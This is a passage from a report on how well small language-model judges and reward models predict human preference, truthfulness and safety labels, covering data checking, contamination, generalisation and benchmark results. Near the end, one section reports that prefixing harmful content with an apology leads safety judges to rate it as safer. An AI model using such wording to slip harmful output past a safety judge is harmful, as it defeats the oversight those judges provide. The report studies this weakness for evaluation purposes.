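| Plus labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and responses | 71.4 |
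| Plus labels from annotators who also had written guidance for each pair | 72.1 |
| Plus labels from annotators who also had search engines and language models | 74.2 |

Unaided human labels were thus hardly better than no new labels. The improvement came when annotators had guidance and could check facts.

When Liu and colleagues reversed the labels on the 14 million discarded pairs and added them to the training data, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model gained 2.5 points at predicting users' votes. This suggests that many of the original labels were wrong, though the researchers did not verify them and warn that some may have been correct.

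The checking makes the data less useful to anyone interested in minority tastes. Annotators followed set guidelines for each pair instead of giving their own preference, and the second stage favoured labels that matched a model's predictions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a single reward model trained this way may not capture conflicting preferences.

### Could the models have seen the test?

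The training pairs came from public collections, so some could have overlapped with the benchmarks. The researchers removed every pair that shared a run of 13 or more words with the opening prompt of a benchmark conversation. That rule alone would miss prompts under 13 words, such as "What is the capital of Australia?"

They later repeated the search with runs of 5 to 13 words and included the responses as well as the prompts. They used a large language model to check the matches, and none were real test data. Direct copying therefore seems unlikely to explain the scores.

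Subtler overlap is harder to exclude. *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes that matching strings of words does not catch paraphrased test items. Training and test items can also come from the same source. If the public collections include other votes from Arena, the reward models could have learned what that site's users like and how the chatbots they compared tend to write. Using that knowledge to predict more Arena votes would be fair, but it would make the scores a poorer guide to other people's preferences. A test on votes collected after the training data would better measure how well the models predict unseen votes.

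### Models with 400 million parameters

Much smaller models can also learn to compare responses, at least within one subject. In *Tiny Reward Models*, Pan (2025) used ModernBERT, a newer relative of the BERT model from the ELOQUENT contest. The prompt contains an instruction and two responses, then ends with a sentence that identifies the better response as 0 or 1, with the number hidden. The model fills in the number, which resembles its original training task of guessing hidden words. Pan found that this worked much better than adding a standard classification layer.

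Pan trained separate models for chat, reasoning and safety. The chat model had about 180,000 pairs, most of them from Anthropic's crowdworkers. The reasoning model had about 55,000 pairs and the safety model about 42,000. These are the accuracies on RewardBench, in per cent:

| Model | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three specialists, 400M each | 78.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 | 86.4 |
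| One model trained on everything, 400M | 71.0 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 75.6 |
| Three specialists, 150M each | 73.5 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| OpenAssistant reward model, 400M | 82.8 | 38.5 | 73.4 | 64.9 |
| Llama3-SteerLM reward model, 70B | 89.7 | 90.6 | 92.8 | 91.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 93.0 | 84.7 | 81.6 | 86.4 |

Overall, the specialists with 150 million parameters beat the combined model with 400 million. Pan also averaged the specialists' parameters to make one general model, but it did not do well in every subject. Chat was the weakest area, although first training the chat model on ordinary conversations raised its score to 83.9.

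The comparison with the larger models somewhat favors Pan's models. They are given both responses at once, while the official test has reward models score each response separately. Someone must also choose the right specialist for each prompt. Pan tried several settings, including different wordings of the instruction, but doesn't describe a separate set of pairs for choosing among them, so the best scores may be a little too high.

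A single small model can score nearly as well when trained on more data. Skywork's 0.6-billion-parameter model, which covers all subjects and scores one response at a time, reaches 85.2% on the same benchmark. Judges also seem able to learn from fairly small datasets. According to *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter judge trained on 73,000 examples scored 88.2% on RewardBench, close to the 89.1% that Selene Mini scored after training on 577,000.

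### Training on the labels one wants to predict

*LLMAdBench* provides the clearest evidence that human labels can improve a small judge, because it reports the same model's scores before and after training. Ai and colleagues had annotators judge each pair of advertisement placements on six criteria, including how naturally the text flowed, how visible the advertisement was and which version they preferred overall. The data set has 18,576 judgements, half on advertisements marked as sponsored and half on the same advertisements without the mark.

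The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with direct preference optimisation and low-rank adaptation. The right answer was the label a person had given, so if the person had chosen A, "A" was right and both "B" and "Tie" were wrong. The researchers also added a copy of each comparison with the two versions swapped, and reversed its label if it was A or B. They set aside a fifth of the conversations for testing before making these copies, so no conversation appeared in both training and test data.

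| Accuracy on the test conversations | Marked as sponsored | Not marked |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering A, or always B | about 40% | about 41% |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 40.3% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 50.5% | 55.8% |
| Best of eight large judges | 48.1% | 50.3% |
| Majority vote of the eight | 47.9% | 50.4% |

The first row is derived from the accuracy and per-label recall that Ai and colleagues report. It shows that on the unmarked advertisements, the untrained model did worse than always giving the same answer. The model also strongly favoured whichever version came second, correctly predicting 67% of the B labels but only 12% of the A labels. After training, it correctly predicted 63% of the B labels and 50% of the A labels.

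Training also helped with ties, which the small judges in *PRIMEAPE* had handled very poorly. The share of human ties that Qwen3-8B recognised rose from 22% to 53% on unmarked advertisements and from 6% to 21% on marked ones. The Oslo team's training data for the ELOQUENT contest had contained no ties.

The gains varied by criterion. For unmarked advertisements, accuracy on visibility rose from 32% to 70%, while accuracy at predicting which advertisement people would be more likely to click rose only from 42% to 46%. Visibility depends largely on position, and people usually find an advertisement at the start easiest to notice. The model may therefore have learned a few rules about the four possible positions more than it learned to compare texts. A baseline given only the positions of the two advertisements being compared would show how much of the gain comes from such rules.

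The trained model beat the large judges on average, but not on every criterion. On overall preference for marked advertisements, it reached 53.6%, slightly below GPT-5.4's 55.1%. Most of the improvement from training came in the first two passes through the data, and scores hardly changed after the third.

### When training and test examples overlap

*More Human, More Efficient* (Wang and Lee, 2026) reports an even larger lead for a smaller model, but its test is less convincing. Wang and Lee wrote 97 questions about the Singapore Prison Service website and collected seven answers to each from small models. Experts scored every answer twice on six criteria, such as clarity and accuracy, from −2 to 2. These scores rate single answers, so they are not preference labels, although one could derive preferences from them.

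The researchers trained Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters, stored at low precision, to write out the six scores. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha. The trained model reached 0.58, compared with 0.25 for GPT-5 mini, the best of the prompted GPT models. (The abstract gives the lead as 0.23, but the results table gives 0.33.)

To make more training data, Wang and Lee created variants of their examples by rewording the instruction, reordering the question, context and answer, and hiding random words. They set aside 10% of the data for testing only after making these variants, so the training data could have included slightly altered versions of test examples. The model may have memorized their scores.

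Without the variants, the trained model's alpha was at most 0.44, still well above the GPT models' alphas, so training probably helped. But the increase from 0.44 to 0.58, which Wang and Lee attribute to the variants, could come partly from the overlap. Even the 0.44 may be somewhat inflated if the training data included other answers to a test question.

Some of the lead may also come from how the experts used the scale. Alpha falls if one judge is consistently stricter than the other, even when both rank the answers in the same order. A trained model can learn how strict the annotators were, which a prompted model has to guess.

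Training on a small set of labels does not always work this well, as the University of Tennessee's low scores in the ELOQUENT contest showed.

### Do the gains carry over to new tasks?

A trained model can do very well on one benchmark and badly on another. Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that raising the RewardBench score from about 80 to over 90 brought no consistent gain on newer tests. The 27-billion-parameter QRM-Gemma-2 scored 94.4% on RewardBench but only 52.3% on predicting users' votes, where guessing would give about 50%. Skywork's earlier 8-billion-parameter model beat GPT-4o on RewardBench but did worse than it on users' votes.

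One likely reason is that the benchmark's pairs were built partly by automatic methods and then checked by hand, so a model can score well by learning what separates the intended winner from the loser. Users' votes are less predictable and may depend on other things.

Trained judges show a similar gap. J1-Llama-8B, which learned to reason about its verdicts through reinforcement learning, scored 85.7% on RewardBench but 60.3% on users' votes. Taking the majority of 32 verdicts per pair raised its score on users' votes only to 60.6%.

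Huang, Bu and colleagues (2025) argue in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* that a trained judge is not a general substitute for GPT-4, because new subjects and tasks will always appear that its training did not cover. The trained judges they studied did better than GPT-4 on test data similar to their training data, but had several limitations elsewhere.

Selene Mini is a partial answer to this objection, because its developers trained it on many kinds of tasks and tested it on 11 benchmarks outside its training data. It beat the untrained Llama model on ten of them and GPT-4o-mini on six. On the six benchmarks that ask for a choice between two responses, the accuracies were:

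| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | Selene Mini (8B) | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 75.0% | 89.1% | 80.1% |
| EvalBiasBench | 65.0% | 86.3% | 72.5% |
| InstruSum | 60.8% | 73.2% | 70.1% |
| Auto-J | 50.6% | 57.6% | 62.5% |
| HHH | 88.2% | 90.0% | 89.6% |
| LFQA | 73.0% | 68.8% | 73.1% |
| Average | 68.8% | 77.5% | 74.7% |

Training helped on average, but the effect varied widely between benchmarks. The largest gain was on EvalBiasBench, which tests whether known biases mislead a judge. On LFQA, where the judge compares long answers to the same question, training made its judgments worse.

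Selene Mini's agreement with experts also rose on two specialist tasks, from 64% to 74% on medical conversations and from 66% to 72% on answers about company finances. It still outperformed the untrained model when the developers changed the format of the judging prompt.

Wang and Lee also tested their method on recognising emotions in text. After they trained the model again on labels for that task, it reached 82% accuracy, compared with 52% for the best GPT model. This shows that the training method works on a second task, but not that a judge trained on one task can do another.

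A judge can become outdated even when its task stays the same. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained two judges with 8 billion parameters and one with 24 billion to tell correct from incorrect answers to mathematics and general knowledge questions. They trained some versions on answers from older, weaker models and others on answers from newer, stronger ones. Because the labels recorded whether answers were correct, the effects may differ for judges that predict human preferences.

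In mathematics, the researchers trained each of the three judges in three ways. All nine judges trained on older answers were less accurate on newer ones. Eight of the nine judges trained on newer answers were more accurate on those than on older ones, so newer answers are not simply harder to judge. Retraining on newer answers improved accuracy by up to 4.3 points for one of the 8-billion-parameter judges and 7.6 points for the larger judge. The retrained judges were still about as accurate on older answers as the judges they replaced.

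Nearly all the judges were also less accurate on questions they had not seen in training than on new answers to questions they had seen. A developer who tests a judge only on questions from its training data will therefore probably overestimate how well it will do in use.

A judge can be updated without retraining it from scratch. Singh and colleagues took judges trained on older answers and trained them for one more pass on newer ones. Two of the three judges then did nearly as well on newer answers as they did when trained from scratch.

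## Are truthfulness and safety easier to predict than quality?

Truthfulness and safety are easier to predict than quality in some forms of the task but not in others. When the prompt contains the correct answer, the best small judges can tell whether a solution is correct about 90% of the time. They are much less accurate without that answer, and they are poor at predicting which response a person marked as more truthful. Even a very small model can usually tell a refusal from harmful instructions. But when safety specialists chose the safer of two responses, an 8-billion-parameter judge matched only about two thirds of their labels.

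### Three meanings of judging truthfulness

When the prompt includes a correct answer as a reference, comparing another answer with it mostly takes careful reading. Without a reference, the judge has to recall the facts or work out the answer itself. To predict a person's truthfulness label, the judge has to estimate what that person knew, looked up and thought worth marking.

In the Canberra example, a judge with the reference answer "Canberra" only has to check whether both responses contain that name. Without a reference, it has to know when Parliament chose the site, because response B gives a year. To predict the label, it has to guess that the annotator would count 1908 as an error, although that year is defensible. High accuracy on one of these tasks is therefore weak evidence of high accuracy on another.

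### Comparing an answer with a reference

Laddha and colleagues had two chatbots, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, answer 32,412 questions from eight public tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning. Sixteen judge models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters then labelled each of the 64,824 solutions correct or incorrect in two settings. In one, the judge had 10 tokens, enough for a one-word verdict. In the other, it had up to 8,192 tokens and reasoned before answering. The prompt included the reference answer in both settings.

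The table shows accuracy, in per cent, for seven of the judges. It also gives their results on TruthfulQA, one of the eight tests, which asks about common misconceptions. The last row is calculated from how often the two chatbots were right.

| Judge | All tests, one word | All tests, reasoning | TruthfulQA, one word | TruthfulQA, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 67.9 | 76.4 | 58.6 | 68.9 |
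| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2 | 65.5 | 46.7 | 58.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 84.1 | 86.0 | 79.6 | 82.8 |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 88.2 | 87.6 | 81.4 | 82.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.5 | 86.6 | 56.4 | 80.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.8 | 83.7 | 82.7 | 77.3 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 89.6 | 87.2 | 86.0 | 85.5 |
| Always "correct" | 68 | 68 | 60 | 60 |

Phi-4 had the highest accuracy, 89.55%, with one-word verdicts. Phi-4-mini came within about a point of it at roughly a quarter of the size. Llama-3.2-1B scored 43% with one-word verdicts and 66% with reasoning, both lower than it would have scored by calling every solution correct. Formatting problems explain little of this, because 94% of its one-word verdicts were readable.

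Among mid-sized models, size is a poor predictor of accuracy. When the models gave one-word verdicts, Qwen3-1.7B beat Qwen2.5-7B, which is four times as large but from the previous generation. Qwen2.5-7B correctly judged about 96% of mathematics solutions but only 59% of general reasoning solutions. Laddha and colleagues suspect that its developers trained it heavily on mathematics.

Reasoning helped on some tests and hurt on others. On WinoGrande, a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns, it raised Qwen3-4B from 71% to 95%. On GSM-Plus, a set of altered school mathematics problems, it lowered Qwen2.5-3B from 96% to 86%. A judge that has the reference answer can compare two numbers without reasoning. Laddha and colleagues found that judges that reason at length sometimes follow the chatbot's plausible working and accept its wrong answer.

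The best judges may be more accurate than their scores suggest, because the program that sets the labels may have misread some of the chatbots' answers. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test about everyday situations, six judges from two model families, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, all scored between 79.2% and 79.7% with reasoning. Laddha and colleagues attribute these low scores to the common sense that the test demands, but a judge with the reference answer only has to compare two letters, and it would be odd for six different models to fail at that equally often. In 60 to 65% of the top three judges' errors, the judge accepted a solution that the program had marked wrong, which is also consistent with mislabeling.

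Errors in the labels would also help explain why combining judges barely improved accuracy. The best majority vote of three judges reached 89.61%, 0.06 percentage points above Phi-4 alone. When judges read and criticised each other's verdicts before voting again, accuracy fell, partly because judges with the right verdict changed it to match two that were wrong.

Weaker judges were also sensitive to instructions about how to grade. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 87% to 77% when prompted to act as a supportive teacher who gives partial credit. Phi-4-mini, when it reasoned first, fell from 88% to 76% when prompted to act as a highly critical reviewer. Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B, when giving one-word verdicts, changed by less than a percentage point in any role.

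Comparing an answer with a reference is harder when a correct answer can take several forms. In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had at least two people check each answer to a set of reasoning questions. They found that model judges often rejected correct answers that listed values in a different order from the reference or left an expression unsimplified.

They also built a harder set of 1,000 answers on which five larger models had split three to two. About 71% of these answers are wrong, so a judge that rejected every answer would score the same. Qwen3-4B scored 72% and Llama-3.1-8B 43%. Small models trained to check answers did better. CompassVerifier-3B scored 85% and the half-billion-parameter xVerify 78%, compared with 73% for GPT-4o.

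### Judging truth without a reference

Yan and colleagues also ran the same judges on the same answers without the reference in the prompt. Half of the 2,000 answers in the main *VerifyBench* set are correct, so guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | With reference | Without reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61.0% | 55.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.1% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1% | 62.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% | 74.4% |
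| Qwen3-8B | 94.0% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8% | 78.9% |

Qwen3-4B makes one error in 12 with the reference answer and one in four without it. The larger models lose nearly as much accuracy, so the difficulty is not specific to small judges. A company that tests a judge on questions with known answers, then uses it on customers' questions that have none, should expect accuracy closer to that in the right-hand column, or lower if the questions are harder.

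*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tests the same ability on pairs of responses. It uses difficult questions with known answers in college-level knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and the researchers kept the questions it got right only some of the time. They paired a correct response with an incorrect one, which gave 350 pairs. Because one model wrote both responses, a judge can't rely on differences in style between models.

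Every judge compared each pair in both orders. A judge counted as wrong on a pair if it chose different responses in the two orders or called a tie both times. A judge that always chose the first response would therefore score 0%, and one that guessed at random each time would score 25%. A reward model that guessed would score 50%, because the order of the responses does not affect its ratings.

| Model | Accuracy on *JudgeBench* |
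|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | 40.9% |
| Skywork judge, trained from Llama-3.1-8B | 53.4% |
| GRM-Gemma-2B, reward model | 59.4% |
| InternLM2-7B, reward model | 59.4% |
| Skywork reward model, from Llama-3.1-8B | 62.3% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 56.6% |
| o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting, prompted | 80.9% |

The small reward models do better than guessing and slightly outscore GPT-4o, but GPT-4o is at a disadvantage because the pairs contain its own mistakes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 64% to 45% when the researchers built the pairs from its responses instead. The margin of error is about 5 points, so the differences between the reward models could be due to chance. On programming, four of the five reward models Tan and colleagues tested, including one with 27 billion parameters, scored exactly 50%.

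Tan and colleagues also asked four large models to solve the problems themselves. Each model was usually about as accurate at solving as at judging, such as 55% and 57% for GPT-4o. This may explain why a small model has trouble without a reference, since noticing a subtle error in a physics answer takes much of the knowledge needed to answer the question. However, the models were more accurate as judges than as solvers on mathematics, and less accurate on programming.

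These results are from 2024 and early 2025, and newer models do much better. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a technical report on an openly documented family of language models, reports that Qwen3.6-27B averages 84% across the four *JudgeBench* categories. That model has twice as many parameters as the largest models counted as small here, but its score shows how quickly this ability is improving. Each *JudgeBench* pair has a correct answer, so disagreement between people doesn't limit the score a model can reach.

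### Predicting which response a person found more truthful

A model that judges facts well may still predict people's labels badly. On truthfulness in *PRIMEAPE*, the three small judges had a lower macro-F1 than a baseline that always gives the same answer.

Human scores for summaries allow a direct comparison between truthfulness and other criteria. Laddha and colleagues had their judges score 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles from 1 to 5 on four criteria, and compared the scores with those of human experts. One criterion was consistency, which means that the summary reports the article accurately, so the article serves as a kind of reference. The experts' scores are for single texts and are not preference labels.

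Laddha and colleagues measured how similarly judges and experts ranked the summaries, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The average correlation for the eight best judges was 0.52 for coherence, 0.47 for consistency (accuracy), 0.43 for relevance and 0.36 for fluency. When they reduced the scores to two labels, good (4 or 5) and not good, agreement (kappa) was highest on consistency for all eight judges. Consistency was therefore easier to judge than relevance or fluency, but whether it was easier than coherence depends on the measure.

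In another test, the same judges rated the overall quality of 80 conversations from MT-Bench, and the judges' ranking changed a great deal. Phi-4, the best at checking answers, fell to ninth of the 16, with a correlation of 0.22. Phi-4-Reasoning, a version that always reasons at length, came first with 0.57. Laddha and colleagues conclude that checking answers and scoring quality require different abilities.

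However, that test measured agreement with two much larger language models, with 120 and 397 billion parameters. The summary test measured agreement with human scores, and Phi-4 came first. Its fall to ninth place on conversations therefore shows that it scores them differently from the large models, but not how well it would predict people's opinions of them.

People's truthfulness labels follow the facts more closely when annotators check those facts. Tan and colleagues argue that on difficult questions people may prefer the answer that sounds more plausible or is simply longer. They don't measure this, but the Skywork experiment supports it indirectly, since human labels improved the reward model most when annotators could look up facts. *PRIMEAPE*'s annotators looked up facts as part of the job, but Arena voters don't have to.

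Tan and colleagues avoid annotators' mistakes by taking their labels from answer keys. In their view, a judge should consider first whether a response follows the instructions, then whether it is correct, and only then its style. This is a sensible way to decide which response is better, but it is less useful for predicting the vote of someone who didn't notice an error.

Models disagree with each other more about accuracy than about harm. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 language models compare pairs of responses overall and on 87 separate attributes. When two models preferred different responses overall, they still agreed 91.5% of the time on which response was more harmful, but only 64.2% of the time on which was more factually accurate. The wording of the attribute may matter, because they agreed 89.2% of the time on which response contained more hallucinations (invented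 statements). Models can agree and all be wrong, so these figures do not measure how often the models' judgments are correct.

### Why clear violations are easier to detect

A judge can often recognise a dangerous response without comparing it with anything. If one response gives instructions for making a weapon and the other refuses, nearly everyone would choose the refusal. When both responses are acceptable, the judge has to compare how good they are.

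Suppose a judge rates the harm in each response from 0 to 10, and its ratings vary randomly around the right value with a standard deviation of 1 point. If a refusal deserves a 1 and harmful instructions deserve an 8, the judge will almost never rank them in the wrong order. If two acceptable responses deserve 1 and 1.5, it will rank them correctly only about 64% of the time. Two people whose ratings vary this much would choose the same response in about 54% of such pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

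Judges score high on tests with clear violations. In RewardBench 2, each item has four responses, so guessing is right 25% of the time. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes the benchmark's safety category as testing refusal of harmful requests and its factuality category as testing accuracy without hallucinations. In *Apertus 1.5*, three judges with 27 to 235 billion parameters chose the right response for 92 to 95% of safety items and 68 to 80% of factuality items.

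Much smaller models can also do well on this kind of safety test. Pan's specialized safety model, with 400 million parameters, scored 89% on the one in the original RewardBench. But a model can score well on such tests by learning to recognize refusals, which helps little when neither response is a refusal.

### Agreement with safety specialists

*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested judges on more varied comparisons. Safety specialists wrote 576 prompts about five kinds of harm, and the researchers paired responses from several chatbots to make 2,303 pairs. For four kinds of harm, three trained annotators chose the safer response by majority vote. For child sexual abuse material, which makes up half the data, two experts annotated each pair, and the more senior expert settled any disagreement.

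Eleven judges from five model families labelled the same pairs. Each family included a larger and a smaller model, and the GPT-4 family included a third. Only Llama 3 8B is known to be small in the sense used here. The other smaller models either have far more than 14 billion parameters or come from companies that have not published their size. The table shows how often the judges matched the human label.

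| Kind of harm | Pairs | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | All eleven judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse material | 1,152 | 73% | 78% | 66–78% |
| Sexually explicit content | 484 | 54% | 59% | 47–73% |
| Toxicity | 428 | 66% | 69% | 64–70% |
| Misinformation | 131 | 54% | 60% | 50–61% |
| Self-harm | 108 | 54% | 59% | 47–59% |
| All pairs | 2,303 | 66% | 71% | 62–71% |

Larger models were sometimes slightly better than smaller ones from the same family. The larger model scored 3 to 5 points higher overall in the Llama, Mistral and Claude families. But both versions of Cohere's Command R scored 62%, and GPT-4o mini scored 69% to GPT-4o's 68%. A majority vote of the five smaller models reached 70%, nearly as good as the best single judge.

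For sexually explicit content, misinformation and self-harm, Llama 3 8B matched only 54% of labels. Choosing a response at random would match nearly half if annotators rarely called a tie, and with so few pairs the difference could be due to chance. The overall figure of 66% depends heavily on child sexual abuse material, which was the best category for all but one of the judges.

Part of the disagreement comes from the instructions. The researchers told the judges to answer "tie" when two responses were equally safe, but encouraged annotators to choose the higher-quality response in that case and allowed them to call a tie only if the responses were very similar. A judge that followed its instructions perfectly would therefore fail to match some labels, and some of those labels record quality more than safety. The annotators also had training and a detailed guide to what counts as unsafe,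 while the judges had a short prompt with two examples.

The study also showed that wording unrelated to safety can change a verdict. In one example, a chatbot wrote tweets claiming that aircraft trails are a secret spraying programme. The researchers added an apology and a statement that it could not respond before the tweets, but left the tweets in. Most judges tended to rate a response as safer with such an opening than without it. These included Llama 3 8B, which also often preferred whichever of two nearly identical responses came first. Adding an invented source made several judges rate a response as less safe. Longer wording with the same meaning had little effect when the two responses came from different chatbots.

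Apologies often accompany real refusals, so a judge that relies on them will agree with people on many ordinary pairs. But it will fail when a response apologises and then complies. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that judges that agreed with people more often were not necessarily harder to mislead this way, so a developer has to test for this weakness separately.

### Why people differ on borderline cases

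The experts who labelled child sexual abuse material agreed on 97% of pairs, far more often than the crowdworkers in *Safe RLHF*, who compared more varied responses. The two groups also had different training, but the difference in agreement is consistent with the calculation above, because people can agree almost perfectly on severe violations and much less often on close comparisons.

Even careful readers may disagree because they weigh caution differently. In one of Cao and colleagues' examples, a user who has had a tooth removed asks how to look after themselves. One response recommends flossing and keeping the mouth from getting too dry. The other gives no advice and refers the user to a doctor or nurse. Six of seven people found the referral more cautious, and all seven found the advice more specific, but four preferred the advice, two preferred the referral and one chose neither. By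 contrast, 13 of the 21 models chose the referral.

Annotators asked which response is "safer" may still disagree. One may consider the harm that bad dental advice could do, while another considers the harm of giving none. They may also apply different rules. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, point out that a request about alcohol counts as unsafe in many Arabic-speaking countries but is ordinary elsewhere. Similarly, a journalist may need an accurate description of violence that a general chatbot should not give.

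Writing the rules into the prompt may not remove this ambiguity. Alloula and colleagues tested 13 judges, three of them trained specifically for safety, on requests that professional annotators had labelled safe or unsafe. When the researchers changed the definition of safety, the judges mostly kept applying the boundary they had learned in training, but new facts influenced their judgments more. For 194 requests containing slang or references from after July 2024, a short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the average F1 score by 0.06.

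A judge that scores well on a public safety test may therefore still fail to apply a company's own rules. To check this, the company would need examples labelled under those rules, including some where its policy differs from the usual one.

Safety classifiers, which are models trained specifically for safety, are also limited as predictors of preferences because they typically label a single request or response as safe or unsafe. A developer can infer a preference when a classifier labels one response safe and the other unsafe, but when it labels both safe, the only possible prediction is a tie. That suits everyday data such as *PRIMEAPE*, where nearly all safety labels are ties, but it does not help when annotators have to choose the safer of two acceptable responses.

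### Easier than quality?

The small Skywork reward models, which matched 65 to 77% of chatbot users' votes, provide a rough comparison for quality.

Comparing an answer with a reference is clearly easier than that. Several judges with 4 billion parameters or fewer reach 86 to 92%, and some of their remaining errors may come from mistakes in the labels.

Judging truth without a reference answer is not clearly easier than predicting quality. Prompted judges with 4 to 8 billion parameters scored 64 to 76% on ordinary reasoning questions, and reward models with 2 to 8 billion scored about 60% on the hard pairs in *JudgeBench*. Accuracy has more room to improve here than on users' votes, because the correct answer doesn't vary from person to person.

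Small judges are usually worse at predicting a person's truthfulness label than a method that always gives the same answer, although the task can look easy because ties are so common.

Recognising a clear safety violation is easier than predicting quality, even for a model with 400 million parameters. Predicting which of two responses a specialist would label safer is probably no easier than predicting quality, since Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model, matched 66% of the specialists' labels and only 54% for three of the five kinds of harm. A newer model of the same size might do better, but it would still have to match the annotators' view of how much caution is enough.

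## Why is subjective quality the hardest to predict?

When people choose between two poems, or between a short answer and a detailed one, neither response has to be wrong. Models predict such choices badly, and there are three common explanations. People may disagree too much for a model to learn from their labels. Models may have learned to detect errors but not to recognise what people like. Or models may lack information about the person who is choosing.

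Votes from one online community were consistent enough that an 8-billion-parameter model trained on them predicted 78% of preferences between short stories, up from 58% before training. A model can therefore learn some kinds of taste, but most reward models trained on other material do little better than guessing when neither text contains an obvious error. Giving prompted models information about the individual judge has helped some of them, though less than ordinary training on many people's labels.

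### When both responses are acceptable

Jia and colleagues collected 10,794 Arena votes on creative and everyday questions that did not require technical accuracy. Two annotators looked at 50 of the response pairs and found both responses acceptable in over 92% of them.

The researchers then tested seven reward models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on part of these votes. The table compares the results, in per cent, with the models' scores on RewardBench 2, which mostly tests correctness:

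| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Subjective votes |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, from Llama (8B) | 84.1 | 68.7 |
| Skywork-V2, from Qwen3 (8B) | 78.4 | 66.9 |
| Skywork-V2, from Llama (3B) | 74.7 | 66.9 |
| Skywork v0.2 (8B) | 71.8 | 62.1 |
| Tulu 3, version for RewardBench 2 (8B) | 68.2 | 60.0 |
| Llama base, version for RewardBench 2 (8B) | 64.9 | 61.0 |
| Tulu 3 (8B) | 59.0 | 62.3 |

The three best models on RewardBench 2 are also the three best at predicting the votes, so skill at judging correctness seems to help a little. The other four models show no such link. For example, the ordinary Tulu 3 model trails Skywork v0.2 by 13 points on RewardBench 2 but matches it on the votes.

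Jia and colleagues conclude that people have no unified preference on such questions. Some users wanted detail, for example, and others wanted brevity. For each pair of responses, they had GPT-4o suggest criteria by which either one would win. A program then sorted all the criteria into two groups by meaning, and the groups were unrelated to which response had won. This test is weak because such a program divides text by the largest difference in meaning, which may have nothing to do with winning.

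After training on the preference votes, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved from 59.5% to 64.6% on one test set but fell from 65.1% to 62.3% on another, so it learned little that generalized.

Still, the votes cannot be pure noise. Disagreement between users limits a model's accuracy, so a model can match 68.7% of single votes only if two users would agree on at least 57% of the pairs. But the shared signal may be weak, and the highest achievable accuracy may not be far above 69%.

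### Fifteen million forum votes

If a shortage of labels were the only problem, training on far more of them should help. Wang and colleagues trained WorldPM models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of forum answers. Throughout training, they measured log loss on 12 other test sets. A lower loss means better predictions.

| Kind of test | 1.5B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
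| Adversarial (3 sets): the worse response looks good but has an error or misses the point | Loss fell | Loss fell | Loss fell |
| Objective (6 sets): one response is correct | No set improved | Slight gains on two sets, losses rose on some harder ones | Loss fell throughout |
| Subjective (3 sets): Arena votes, expert labels and GPT-4's labels | No gain from more data | No gain from more data | No gain from more data |

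On the subjective tests, the 1.5-billion-parameter model differed clearly from the other two, but the 7-billion and 72-billion ones performed about the same.

The same training thus made models better at detecting flawed answers but not at predicting opinions, as one would expect if they learn about errors more easily than about taste. The data may be part of the reason. StackExchange users mostly ask questions that have a right answer, so their votes may contain little information about taste. In an earlier comparison, a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on votes from the site's mathematics board predicted 62.9% of Arena votes, about as many as one trained on votes from the whole site (62.8%). Presumably, the models learned about something general that carried over to Arena, such as clarity or completeness.

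Log loss can also obscure gains in accuracy, because it penalises overconfidence. If 70% of people prefer A in every pair, a model that always gives A a 90% chance picks the popular response every time but has a higher expected loss than one that always gives A 50%. A model that grows more confident with training can therefore become more accurate while its loss stays flat or rises.

### Does style hide the benefit of size?

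Wang and colleagues suspect that style explains much of the flat result. Early in training, their models relied heavily on length. On held-out StackExchange pairs, the models were right 82% of the time when people had preferred the longer answer and 57% of the time when people had preferred the shorter one. With more training, accuracy rose on pairs where people had preferred the shorter answer and stayed about the same on the rest, so the models relied less on length. Larger models also relied on it less.

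A model that stops rewarding length does better on StackExchange but can score lower elsewhere. If Arena voters like long, heavily formatted responses, its predictions will match their votes less often, even if it judges the content better.

To separate style from content, the researchers added four style differences to the model's score difference: length and the numbers of lists, headings and bold passages.

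adjusted difference = α × (score of A − score of B) + β × (style differences between A and B)

They chose the weights α and β separately for each model to fit the human labels as closely as possible. Each model therefore has the amount of style preference that best fits those labels, so the remaining differences between the models should come mainly from how they judge content.

After this adjustment, the 72-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion one on Arena votes and expert labels but stayed slightly behind on GPT-4's labels, so size may matter after all. More training data still did not help, and Wang and colleagues leave the reason open. Overconfidence is an unlikely cause, because α rescales the scores. Style cannot fully explain it either, because more data also failed to help on the expert labels, where the adjustment barely changed the results.

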